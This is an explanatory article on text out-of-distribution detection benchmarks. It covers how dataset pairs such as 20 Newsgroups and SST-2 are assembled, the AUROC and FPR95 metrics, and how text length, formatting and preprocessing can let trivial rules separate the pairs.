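# Shortcut-separable dataset pairs in text out-of-distribution benchmarks

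## What is a text out-of-distribution benchmark, and when is it separable by a shortcut?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. For text, researchers usually test it by taking two existing datasets, treating one as familiar and the other as unfamiliar, and measuring how well a detector tells them apart. Detectors now score close to perfect on several of these tests, but some of the dataset pairs differ so plainly in length, wording or layout that a one-line rule also separates them.

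A detector is useful because a model usually produces an answer whether or not the text resembles anything it has seen. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. A much smaller mismatch can also cause bad output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC articles and gave it articles from CNN; a common result was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A system that detects the mismatch can decline to answer or pass the text to a person. Ren and colleagues also describe a less drastic policy, selective generation, in which the model writes a summary where it is likely to do well and abstains elsewhere. Dialogue systems have a similar need because their developers train them on a finite list of intents (the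 things a user may want done), and users ask for things that are not on it.

### How a benchmark works

In principle, a text is out-of-distribution if it is very improbable under the process that generated the training data. Hofmann and colleagues define the term this way, with a cut-off on the probability. Nobody knows that probability for natural language, so benchmarks instead use something observable, the dataset a text came from.

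The researcher first picks an in-distribution (ID) dataset, fits the detector on one part of it and keeps the rest for the test. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways to get the out-of-distribution (OOD) texts. Annotators can supply them, the researcher can hold back some classes of the ID dataset, or the researcher can borrow texts from another dataset. Borrowing takes little work because both datasets already exist, but most of the trouble with shortcuts comes from it. The detector then gives every test text an anomaly score, with a high score meaning "unfamiliar", and the researcher compares the scores of the ID and OOD texts.

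The benchmark labels each text as ID or OOD according to the dataset it came from. If newsgroup posts are the ID set and film-review sentences the OOD set, a review sentence counts as OOD even if it would fit in a newsgroup thread about cinema. The pairing can also be unrealistic. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) object to tests that pair, for example, a sentiment dataset with a dataset of logical-inference questions, arguing that users typically know what a system is for and rarely send it inputs meant for another task.

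### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers summarise the comparison. Suppose a detector gives five ID texts the anomaly scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and five OOD texts the scores 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random OOD text gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID text, with ties counting one half. The curve plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. With five texts on each side, there are 25 comparisons. The OOD texts at 5, 6, 7 and 8 each score higher than four ID texts and lower than the one at 9, which gives 16 points, and the OOD text at 10 scores higher than all five, which gives 5 more. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 0.84. If the lowest OOD text had scored 4 instead of 5, it would have tied with an ID text, and the AUROC would have been 20.5/25, or 0.82. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is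 perfect separation. A value near 0 also means that the two groups hardly overlap, but the ID texts get the higher scores.

A deployed system needs a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts, so lower is better. With only five ID texts, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold is 9. Four of the five OOD texts score below 9, so the detector accepts them too, and the FPR95 is 0.80.

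So the same ten scores give a decent AUROC but a very poor FPR95, which is due to a single unusual ID text. Real detectors can even rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Hofmann and colleagues took a summariser trained on BBC news and tested it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A perplexity score computed on the model's output had a worse AUROC than a Mahalanobis score (0.42 against 0.63) but a better FPR95 (0.78 against 0.89). Both scores are explained below.

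Papers also disagree about which class is "positive". In Lang and colleagues' account, ID texts are usually the positive class, which yields the FPR95 just defined. Arora and colleagues instead use OOD texts as the positive class. Their measure, FAR95, sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD texts, and reports the share of ID texts flagged by mistake. On the toy scores, the detector must flag every text scoring 5 or more to catch all five OOD texts. It then also flags one ID text, the one at 9, so FAR95 is 0.20, whereas FPR95 was 0.80. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats harmful prompts as the OOD class and reports FAR95 under the name "FPR@95", meaning the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones.

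*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) notes that swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of every score leaves AUROC unchanged, so this confusion does not affect it.

### Four families of detection score

The detectors differ in how they compute the anomaly score. Many papers define a score that is high for familiar text; reversing its sign turns it into an anomaly score.

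A topic classifier gives each topic a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest, the **maximum softmax probability**, as a measure of familiarity. If even the most probable topic gets only 0.4, the text may belong to none of them. They warned that the probability means little in isolation, since a handwritten-digit classifier shown random noise was 91% confident on average. The score can still work if OOD inputs tend to get lower values than ID inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that the score measures doubt about which ID label to assign rather than whether the input belongs to any of them. An ambiguous ID text therefore looks unfamiliar, while an OOD text with cues for one label looks familiar.

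**Likelihood and perplexity.** A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Adding up the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of the whole text:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

No term in the sum is above zero, so a longer text nearly always has a lower total. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.1, a 10-token sentence has a log-likelihood of about −23 and a 200-token review about −461, though the model finds both equally predictable. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging before it exponentiates:

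$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Both texts then have a perplexity of 10. (The formula in Arora and colleagues lacks the minus sign, so a low value marks an OOD text.) Without this correction, raw log-likelihood had an AUROC near 0 when Arora and colleagues used paragraph-length film reviews as the ID set and one- or two-sentence reviews as the OOD set. The short reviews received higher likelihoods than the ID reviews, which Arora and colleagues attributed to their length. Reversing the sign would have produced an AUROC near 1, but the detector would in effect have been counting words.

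For a model that summarises or translates, the perplexity in question is usually that of the output the model writes, given the input.

**Mahalanobis distance.** A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and texts that the network treats alike get embeddings that lie close together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, working with images, computed the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each ID class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. The anomaly score of an input with embedding $h(x)$ is its squared distance from the nearest class mean, adjusted for that spread:

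$$\min_c \; (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

If embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 1 and 100 among ID texts, a text 5 units from the mean along the first coordinate scores 25, and a text 5 units away along the second scores 0.25. For tasks without classes, such as summarisation, Ren and colleagues fit a single mean and covariance to all the training texts.

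The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that the image embeddings they tested failed a statistical test of that assumption. They instead scale every embedding to length one and score a test input by its **nearest-neighbour distance**, which is the distance to its $k$-th nearest ID embedding ($k = 50$ in one experiment). An input close to one or two stray training examples but far from the rest still gets a high score.

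Both distance scores depend entirely on what the embedding contains, so neither shows why a text is far from the ID set. The text's subject may be new, or the text may be eight words long while the ID texts run to several paragraphs.

### Background shift and semantic shift

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on DNA sequences from known bacteria and hoped that new bacteria would get low likelihoods. The AUROC was only 0.626, because likelihood depended heavily on the overall proportion of the letters G and C, which carries little information about the patterns characteristic of a particular group. To describe the difference, they proposed treating an input as a background part, governed by such general statistics, plus a semantic part.

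Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to labelled text. They split the features of a text $x$ with label $y$ into background features $\phi_b(x)$, whose distribution is the same for every label, and semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, whose distribution depends on the label:

$$p(\phi_b(x)\mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x)\mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

A background shift is a change in features that don't determine the labels. For example, film and book reviews use much the same words for praise, but "movie" is common in one and "book" in the other. A semantic shift is a change in the features that do determine the labels, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. Real dataset pairs often involve both shifts, and Arora and colleagues classify each pair by whichever seems more prominent. They also assume that the two sets of features are independent, which they acknowledge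 is a simplification. Whether a feature is background or semantic depends on the task. Formality, for instance, is a background feature when classifying sentiment but would be a semantic one when classifying formality.

The distinction predicts which detector will do well. Since the background features have the same distribution under every label, they don't affect the classifier's ideal label probabilities, and the maximum softmax probability should barely change when they shift. Likelihood depends on the whole text, so it should change. In one of Arora and colleagues' pairs, the ID texts are sentences from film reviews and the OOD texts are reviews of local businesses. The sentiment classifier was as accurate on the business reviews as on its own test set (94.4% against 93.8%) and just as confident, so its maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of only 0.575, compared with 0.987 for perplexity.

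### Shortcut-separable pairs

The language model may have scored 0.987 by recognising an unfamiliar subject, but it could have got the same score by responding to punctuation or to some convention of the website that collected the reviews.

A dataset pair is shortcut-separable if a rule using only surface features, such as length, word counts or formatting, can tell the two datasets apart almost perfectly. This is a matter of degree, since a sophisticated detector has almost no room to improve on a rule with an AUROC of 0.99 but plenty of room to improve on one with 0.70. Length and line breaks are usually background in the sense above, but vocabulary carries both style and subject matter, so a rule based on words may pick up some of the meaning that the benchmark is supposed to test.

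In an invented example, the ID set is five newsgroup posts of 120, 150, 210, 300 and 640 words, and the OOD set is five film-review sentences of 6, 9, 14, 19 and 22 words. The anomaly score is the negative word count, so shorter texts get higher scores. The OOD text scores higher in all 25 ID-OOD pairs, giving an AUROC of 1.0 and an FPR95 of 0, although the score uses only length. A detector that perfectly separated the two sets by content would get the same two figures.

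Published results show this pattern. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) applied the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores to embeddings from RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, without adapting it to the ID texts. With newsgroup posts as the ID set and film-review sentences as the OOD set, both scores had an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR95 of 0. When Hofmann and colleagues tested the summariser trained on BBC articles, the Mahalanobis score on the input text had an AUROC of 0.998 against casual dialogues but only 0.69 against articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Dialogues differ from BBC articles in both topic and layout, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from the AUROC of 0.998. Hofmann and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably performance on specific datasets indicates a general ability to detect OOD text.

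Shortcut-separability is a property of the two datasets, and a detector with a perfect score on such a pair may well be recognising meaning rather than using the shortcut. Testing this requires texts for which the two explanations predict different results, and the toy pair contains none. Two examples would be a two-line newsgroup post and a 300-word film review. The word-count rule would get both wrong, while a detector that recognised the subject would get both right.

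## Which dataset pairs are commonly used, and how do they differ on the surface?

The invented newsgroup posts and film-review sentences resemble a real pair, 20 Newsgroups and SST-2. It is one of a few pairs that researchers assembled between 2016 and 2021 from datasets made for other purposes, and papers on large language models still use it.

### How the pairs came about

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often used low-quality or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel used public datasets instead and hoped that other researchers would adopt the same tests. In one test, they trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews by amateurs, and used product reviews and snippets by professional film critics as the OOD texts. In other tests,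 they held out some subjects of a topic dataset, such as five of the 20 groups in 20 Newsgroups. They also tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* with tweets and weblog posts. The weblog posts were harder to detect, which Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed to their style being closer to newswire.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) borrowed more datasets than earlier work. Outlier exposure means training a classifier to be unsure about texts from an extra dataset, in the hope that it will also be unsure about other kinds of unfamiliar text. The paper tested this with three ID sets: 20 Newsgroups, the questions in TREC and the film-review sentences in SST. It paired each with the same ten outside collections, for 30 pairs in total. Five were IMDB, restaurant reviews from Yelp, photo descriptions (Multi30K), sentences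 from a translation dataset (WMT16) and sentences from SNLI, a dataset for logical inference. The other five were the answers, emails, newsgroup posts, reviews and weblogs of the English Web Treebank. Some pairs are odd tests of unfamiliar meaning because both datasets contain the same kind of text. SST and IMDB both contain film reviews, and 20 Newsgroups and the Treebank's newsgroup section both contain newsgroup posts.

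In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) used one ID set, SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative labels. The OOD sets were 20 Newsgroups, WMT16, Multi30K and two inference datasets, SNLI and RTE. They also trained a sentiment classifier on either SST-2 or IMDB and measured its accuracy on the other. They did not use this pair for detection because a good classifier should cope with the change rather than flag it.

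In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) considered text to still lack a well-established benchmark. They extended the 2020 list, and several later papers adopted the result. They required that an OOD text not belong to any ID class, and checked this by reading the label descriptions and looking through samples. SST-2, IMDB, TREC-10 and 20 Newsgroups each serve as the ID set in turn, with the others as OOD sets, except that SST-2 and IMDB are never paired because they share labels. Two inference datasets (RTE and MNLI) and two translation datasets (WMT16 and Multi30K) serve only as OOD sets. The translation datasets have no classes for a classifier to learn. The inference labels cover every relation that two sentences can have, so it is hard to say what would fall outside them. The scheme yields 26 ID-OOD pairs in total.

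The rule applies only to labels, so it allows any difference in length, punctuation or layout, and datasets made for different tasks are likely to differ greatly. The pairs are still appealing because the datasets are public, the ID sets come with labels for training a classifier, and a newsgroup post about motorcycles is clearly neither a positive nor a negative film review. If the difference were less obvious, someone would have to check whether each OOD text really was OOD.

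In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues excluded pairs of this kind as unrealistic. They instead paired datasets made for the same task, within each of two groups: SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, and SNLI, MNLI and RTE. They also split two datasets by class, News Category, which contains HuffPost news items, and a set of Wikipedia texts. The same-task pairs are more realistic, but their texts can still look very different, as those in IMDB and SST-2 do.

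*kFolden* (Li et al., 2021) introduced another alternative, a group of benchmarks made from topic-classification data. One uses 11 of the 20 newsgroups as the ID set and the other nine as the OOD set, and both sets cover the same broad subjects. Others use different splits of ten Reuters news topics. A few still take the ID and OOD sets from different sources, such as one that pairs Yahoo! Answers with news articles from the same five subject areas.

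### Reuse in later papers

None of these alternatives displaced the older pairs. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) kept Zhou and colleagues' four ID sets and replaced only one OOD set, MNLI, with SNLI. Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 Newsgroups against seven other datasets and IMDB against SST-2, and split News Category by class.

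Later papers used these pairs to test larger models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tests LLaMA models with 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 as ID sets and the other standard datasets as OOD sets. It labels these tests "far-OOD" and adds a "near-OOD" test, which splits the banking requests in CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, by class into an ID half and an OOD half. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) reuses Arora and colleagues' pairing of IMDB against Yelp. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests Llama 2 and Mistral on 20 Newsgroups against SST-2, RTE and IMDB.

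Zhang and colleagues used the same set-up as Uppaal and colleagues and copied the older methods' scores from that paper. This helps explain why the same pairs stay in use, because anyone who introduces a new pair has to rerun all the older methods on it. Software may also encourage reuse, since both text examples on the *Text Classification* documentation page for pytorch-ood, a library of detection methods, use 20 Newsgroups. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which is mainly about programming code, still lists a completely different dataset among the typical sources of OOD data.

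### What the texts look like

**20 Newsgroups** contains roughly 20,000 posts that members of the public wrote in the early 1990s on Usenet, a network of discussion forums that predates the web. Subjects include computer hardware, motorcycles and space. A raw post looks like an email. It opens with header lines giving the sender and subject, often quotes an earlier message with a mark at the start of each line, and may end with a signature. Email addresses and line breaks are common.

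**IMDB** and **SST-2** both contain opinions about films. An IMDB item is a whole review, usually several paragraphs, and some reviews still contain HTML line-break tags from the website. An SST-2 item is one sentence from a review. The widely used copy of SST-2 from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, is in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, so "It's dull, but short." would appear as "it 's dull , but short ."

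Papers have described these two datasets inconsistently. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2020 that SST-2 contains expert reviews and IMDB contains lay reviews, while Chen and colleagues attributed the SST-2 reviews to audience members and called the IMDB reviews more professional. The 2020 description is correct, because SST-2 draws on critics' reviews and IMDB on reviews by the site's users. The outlier-exposure paper by Hendrycks and colleagues says IMDB has "similar statistics" to SST, but the average IMDB review is about 12 times as long as the average SST-2 sentence. These errors don't change any scores, but they concern features that could serve as shortcuts.

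**TREC-10** consists of single questions labeled by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a number. A typical item would be "Who invented the paper clip ?", with a space before the question mark. Most items end in a question mark, while few items in the other datasets do.

Benchmarks use only the English side of the two translation datasets. A **Multi30K** item describes a photograph in a sentence like "A man in a red jacket is walking his dog on a beach." These descriptions tend to be in the present tense and often begin with "A". **WMT16** contains sentences from news stories, with names, dates and figures.

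Each item in **RTE**, **SNLI** and **MNLI** pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For OOD tests, researchers usually join the two into one text, such as "A woman is slicing bread. A person is preparing food." The second part often repeats or paraphrases the first, which is rare in ordinary prose. RTE uses news and Wikipedia text. MNLI mixes many genres, including letters and phone call transcripts. SNLI's premises are photo captions from the same Flickr collection that Multi30K draws on, so a benchmark that uses both as OOD sets tests much the same kind of writing twice.

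**CLINC150** contains short requests to a digital assistant, mostly in lower case and without a final full stop, such as "move fifty dollars into my savings account". Crowd workers wrote requests for 150 intents, and the dataset also has out-of-scope requests that match none of them. **News Category** contains headlines and short summaries that journalists and contributors wrote for HuffPost stories.

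### How long the texts are

Chen and colleagues give the average length of the texts in each dataset they used, apparently in words. MNLI was not among them.

| Dataset | Mean length | Role in their main tests |
|---|---:|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 289 | ID and OOD |
| IMDB | 230 | ID and OOD |
| RTE, premise and hypothesis joined | 48 | OOD only |
| WMT16 | 22 | OOD only |
| SNLI, premise and hypothesis joined | 21 | OOD only |
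| SST-2 | 19 | ID and OOD |
| Multi30K | 13 | OOD only |
| TREC-10 | 10 | ID and OOD |

Two of the datasets have long texts and the other six have short ones, with no average length between 48 and 230. The average newsgroup post is 15 times as long as the average SST-2 sentence and 29 times as long as the average TREC-10 question. Of the 26 pairs in Chen and colleagues' main tests, 14 pair a long dataset with a short one. In the pair with the smallest difference among those 14, the long texts are on average nearly five times as long as the short ones.

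The other 12 pairs are closer in length. SST-2 and SNLI are the closest, at 19 and 21, but the GLUE copy of SST-2 is in lower case with spaces around punctuation, while SNLI's captions have ordinary capitals. 20 Newsgroups and IMDB are the only pair in which both datasets have long texts, but 20 Newsgroups has email headers and IMDB has HTML tags.

ID and OOD texts differ much less in average length when they come from the same dataset. Chen and colleagues followed Arora and colleagues in using the five most frequent News Category classes as the ID set and the other 36 as the OOD set, and the average lengths were 30 and 29. In CLINC150, requests for the 150 intents averaged 8 and out-of-scope requests averaged 9.

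Average length doesn't show how much the texts in a dataset vary. Some newsgroup posts are only a line or two long, and the overlap in length between the two datasets in a pair depends on how many such posts there are.

### How preprocessing changes the surface

Preprocessing may change the texts before they reach a detector. Suppose a raw newsgroup post has an 18-word header, 40 words quoted from an earlier message, 60 words by its author and a 12-word signature. The full post is 130 words, nearly seven times as long as the average SST-2 sentence. If the researcher keeps only the author's own 60 words, the post is about three times as long as that average and loses its email-like layout.

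Truncating long texts can weaken the length cue but strengthen the formatting cue. If the researcher keeps only the first 50 words of the raw post, the result is the 18-word header and 32 words of quotation, with nothing that the author wrote. The post is now closer in length to a review sentence, but the header makes up 36% of it instead of 14%. Some truncation is hard to avoid because models such as RoBERTa read at most 512 tokens.

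It matters, then, which copy of 20 Newsgroups a paper used. The training, validation and test sets add up to 18,828 posts in Zhou and colleagues' paper, and to 18,846 in the papers by Chen and colleagues and Uppaal and colleagues. These totals match two versions in circulation. The 18,828-post version keeps only the sender and subject lines of each header, while the 18,846-post version is missing some header lines but not all. A researcher can strip the headers from either version when loading it, and none of the three groups mentions headers when describing its data. Readers therefore can't tell from those descriptions whether the detectors saw lines beginning "From:" and "Subject:".

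The three groups also split the posts differently. Zhou and colleagues split them at random, with 80% for training. The set sizes in the other two papers match the standard split by date, in which the test posts are later than the training posts. A random split can put a message in the training set and a reply that quotes it in the test set. Those ID test posts will be especially similar to the training posts, which probably makes the pair easier to separate.

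The SST-2 training set has 67,349 items in Zhou and colleagues' paper and 6,920 in Chen and colleagues'. The larger version includes phrases cut from the sentences, some only a few words long, while the smaller one has only whole sentences. Both papers use 1,821 test sentences. A network trained on the larger version has therefore seen many in-distribution texts much shorter than those in its test set.

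Texts from the inference datasets look different depending on whether the premise and hypothesis are joined. In the outlier-exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues used only the hypotheses from SNLI, so their texts were shorter than the joined ones in the table and lacked the repetition. They also filtered out low-quality sentences from the Wikipedia text they used as the extra training dataset.

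Filtering can also change the subject matter. News Category has classes with nearly the same meaning, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture". A split by class frequency can put one in-distribution and the other out, so that some articles are labeled OOD even though their subject is familiar. Uppaal and colleagues avoided this by keeping similar classes on the same side of the split, and also resampled the articles to make the class sizes less uneven. Their test therefore differs from the one with the five most frequent classes, though both are called News Category.

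The choice of model can also remove a cue. Chen and colleagues tested several models, including RoBERTa, which distinguishes capitals from lower case, and uncased BERT, which converts all text to lower case before processing it. The lack of capitals in SST-2 could help a detector that uses RoBERTa, but not one that uses uncased BERT.

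## How well does text length alone separate the pairs?

The average post in 20 Newsgroups is 15 times as long as the average sentence in SST-2, so a program that only counts words should tell most of them apart. It should do much worse with newsgroup posts and IMDB reviews, which average 289 and 230 words. The exact result depends on how much the two sets of lengths overlap, which can't be determined from averages alone.

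### A detector that only counts words

The detector uses the word-count rule from the invented newsgroup example, but takes the logarithm of the word count $L(x)$:

$$s(x) = -\ln L(x)$$

Taking the logarithm of length doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it turns ratios of lengths into differences, which are easier to work with.

This rule assumes that the OOD texts are the shorter ones, which a real detector would not know in advance. If SST-2 were the ID set and 20 Newsgroups the OOD set, the same rule would have an AUROC near 0. A one-class baseline avoids the assumption by measuring how far a text's log-length lies from the ID average $m$, in either direction:

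$$s_{\text{ID}}(x) = \left|\ln L(x) - m\right|$$

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. It treats the mean lengths from Chen and colleagues as medians and assumes that log-lengths in every dataset follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8. Under these assumptions, the AUROC of the rule that knows the right direction is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\left|\ln (M_{\text{ID}}/M_{\text{OOD}})\right|}{0.8\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

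where $M$ is the median length and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. For 20 Newsgroups against SST-2, the logarithm of 289/19 is 2.72. Dividing by 1.13 gives 2.41, and $\Phi(2.41)$ is 0.992. For 20 Newsgroups against IMDB, the logarithm of 289/230 is only 0.23, and the AUROC is 0.580.

The one-class AUROC follows from the same number, $p$. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the signed distances of an OOD text and an ID text from the ID average. The OOD text gets the higher score when $X^2 > Y^2$, which happens when $X-Y$ and $X+Y$ have the same sign. If the spreads are equal, $X-Y$ and $X+Y$ are independent, and each has the expected sign with probability $p$. The AUROC is therefore $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

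| Pair (ID against OOD) | AUROC, direction known | AUROC, one-class | FPR95, direction known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 Newsgroups against SST-2 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.04 |
| SST-2 against IMDB | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.07 |
| 20 Newsgroups against RTE | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.27 |
| SST-2 against Multi30K | 0.631 | 0.535 | 0.88 |
| 20 Newsgroups against IMDB | 0.580 | 0.513 | 0.91 |

How well length separates a pair depends on the ratio of the average lengths, not the difference in words. When it is known which dataset has longer texts, length alone gives an AUROC of about 0.92 or more on all 14 pairs of a long dataset with a short one. It does the same for TREC-10 against RTE, whose average lengths differ by only 38 words but by a factor of 4.8. The remaining 11 of the 26 standard pairs have AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.79.

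Treating mean lengths as medians doesn't change the AUROC, because the mean of a log-normal distribution exceeds the median by a factor that depends only on the spread, and this factor cancels when the spreads are equal. The assumed standard deviation of 0.8 for log length matters more. It implies that about two-thirds of newsgroup posts have between 130 and 640 words, and about two-thirds of review sentences between 9 and 42. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the AUROC for 20 Newsgroups against SST-2 would drop to 0.95, and with 0.5 it would exceed 0.999. Against IMDB, the same two values give 0.55 and 0.63, respectively. At all of these settings, length separates newsgroup posts from single sentences better than from full reviews.

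A log-normal distribution of text lengths is at least plausible. *Contraction of online response to major events* (2013) found that it fitted the lengths of online messages well, including forum posts. It also found a second, smaller peak at 140 characters in one dataset, which looks like the effect of a message length limit. A detector that truncates its input creates a similar peak at its own limit.

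### How length enters likelihood scores

Summed log-likelihood falls as a text gets longer, and content rarely makes up for a large difference in length. Suppose a language model gives the tokens of a newsgroup post an average log-probability of −3. A review sentence one-fifteenth as long would need an average of −45 to have the same total, which is a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per token. Tokens in ordinary review sentences are far more probable than that, so the sentence nearly always gets a higher likelihood than the post, whatever it is about.

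This explains why Arora and colleagues got an AUROC near 0 from summed log-likelihood on IMDB against SST-2. When it caught 95% of the SST-2 sentences, it also flagged nearly all the IMDB reviews. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.969 on the same pair and flagged 17% of the reviews at the same detection rate.

Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal with much larger models. They define likelihood as the product of the token probabilities, so it is not corrected for length. With 20 Newsgroups as the ID set, Llama-7B's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 against SST-2 and 0.755 against IMDB. The table shows some of their results beside the word-counting illustration, with the direction reversed so that longer texts count as more anomalous.

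| OOD set, with 20 Newsgroups as ID | Mean length | Illustrative AUROC, longer is more anomalous | Measured AUROC, likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi30K | 13 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| SST-2 | 19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| News Category | about 30 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| RTE | 48 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| IMDB | 230 | 0.42 | 0.755 |

The close match in the first four rows is partly luck, because the spread of 0.8 was an assumption. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as ranking texts by word count in the wrong direction. For IMDB, by contrast, the likelihood probably reflects something besides length. A few very long posts may inflate the newsgroup average, but even if typical lengths were equal, length alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.5.

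Zhang and colleagues describe the reversal as a tendency of language models to give shorter sentences higher likelihoods, but multiplying token probabilities together is enough to produce it.

Their remedy is to compare the likelihoods that a model gives a text before and after fine-tuning on the ID set. This likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 against both SST-2 and IMDB. But its logarithm is also a sum over tokens. If fine-tuning raised the log-probability of every token by 0.1 in both datasets, a 400-token post would get an anomaly score of −40 and a 25-token sentence −2.5, so the sentence would look more anomalous only because it is shorter. Length can therefore contribute to the perfect result against SST-2, but much less to the one against IMDB, so the IMDB result is more informative.

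Length can also make the plain likelihood look like a better OOD detector than it is. On a collection of SMS messages, with spam as the OOD class, Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.960 from the likelihood and 0.866 from the likelihood ratio. They suggested that deliberate misspellings in spam made the likelihood work better. Length is another possible explanation. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) used a sample of the same collection in which the average spam message was 2.34 times as long as the average normal one. When Saghir averaged over tokens and compared messages of similar length, the likelihood-based score had an AUROC of only 0.298, so spam was usually the more predictable of the two. The two studies used different models, which limits the comparison, but misspellings should have made spam less predictable per token.

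Averaging log-probability over tokens doesn't entirely remove the effect of length. A text's first words are hard to predict because the model has little context, and they make up a larger share of a short text. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, a study of detectors of AI-written text, Janga and Zhan (2026) measured GPT-2's average log-probability per token on human writing. It was −3.46 for 200-token passages and −5.48 for 10-token passages, or perplexities of about 32 and 240.

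Part of the 0.969 for IMDB against SST-2 may therefore still come from length. On the reverse pair, SST-2 against IMDB, the same effect should make the long OOD reviews look more familiar, yet Arora and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.979 from perplexity. A difference in style or formatting must have outweighed the effect of length.

### How length enters embeddings

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores compare one embedding with others and don't sum over tokens. But a language model produces a vector for every token, and the detector has to pool these into one embedding. It can use the vector of CLS, a special token at the start of the text, or average all the token vectors.

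Averages over many tokens vary less than averages over a few. In an idealised case, the tokens of two datasets are drawn independently from the same distribution, with a variance of 1 in every coordinate. If the ID texts have 250 tokens and the OOD texts have 10, the pooled vectors have variances of 0.004 and 0.1 per coordinate. The Mahalanobis score divides by the ID variance, so the average squared distance per coordinate is 1 for ID texts and 25 for OOD texts. If the datasets are swapped, the OOD average is 0.04, and the long OOD texts lie closer to the centre than the ID texts do. The effect is weaker in real texts because their tokens are not independent.

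Chen and colleagues tested how pooling affects a RoBERTa classifier trained on SST-2. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict one property of a text from its embedding. A probe for sentence length was 48.6% accurate when it used the CLS vector of the last layer and 91.3% accurate when it used an average over all tokens and all layers. With the same change in pooling, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on SST-2 against IMDB rose from 0.699 to 0.976. The AUROC barely changed on two tests in which the ID and OOD texts have nearly the same average length, rising from 0.834 to 0.838 on News Category split by class and from 0.976 to 0.979 on CLINC150.

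We would expect this result if the better embeddings exposed length, but it doesn't prove that they do. All ten of Chen and colleagues' probes became more accurate, including one for the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure, and the paper attributes the gain to general linguistic information. Averages over longer texts vary less, but that can't explain the result, since it would make a detector fitted on short sentences score IMDB reviews as more familiar. Length more likely affects the embeddings through position. RoBERTa adds a position vector to each token, so an average over 250 positions differs from an average over 20 even if the words are similar.

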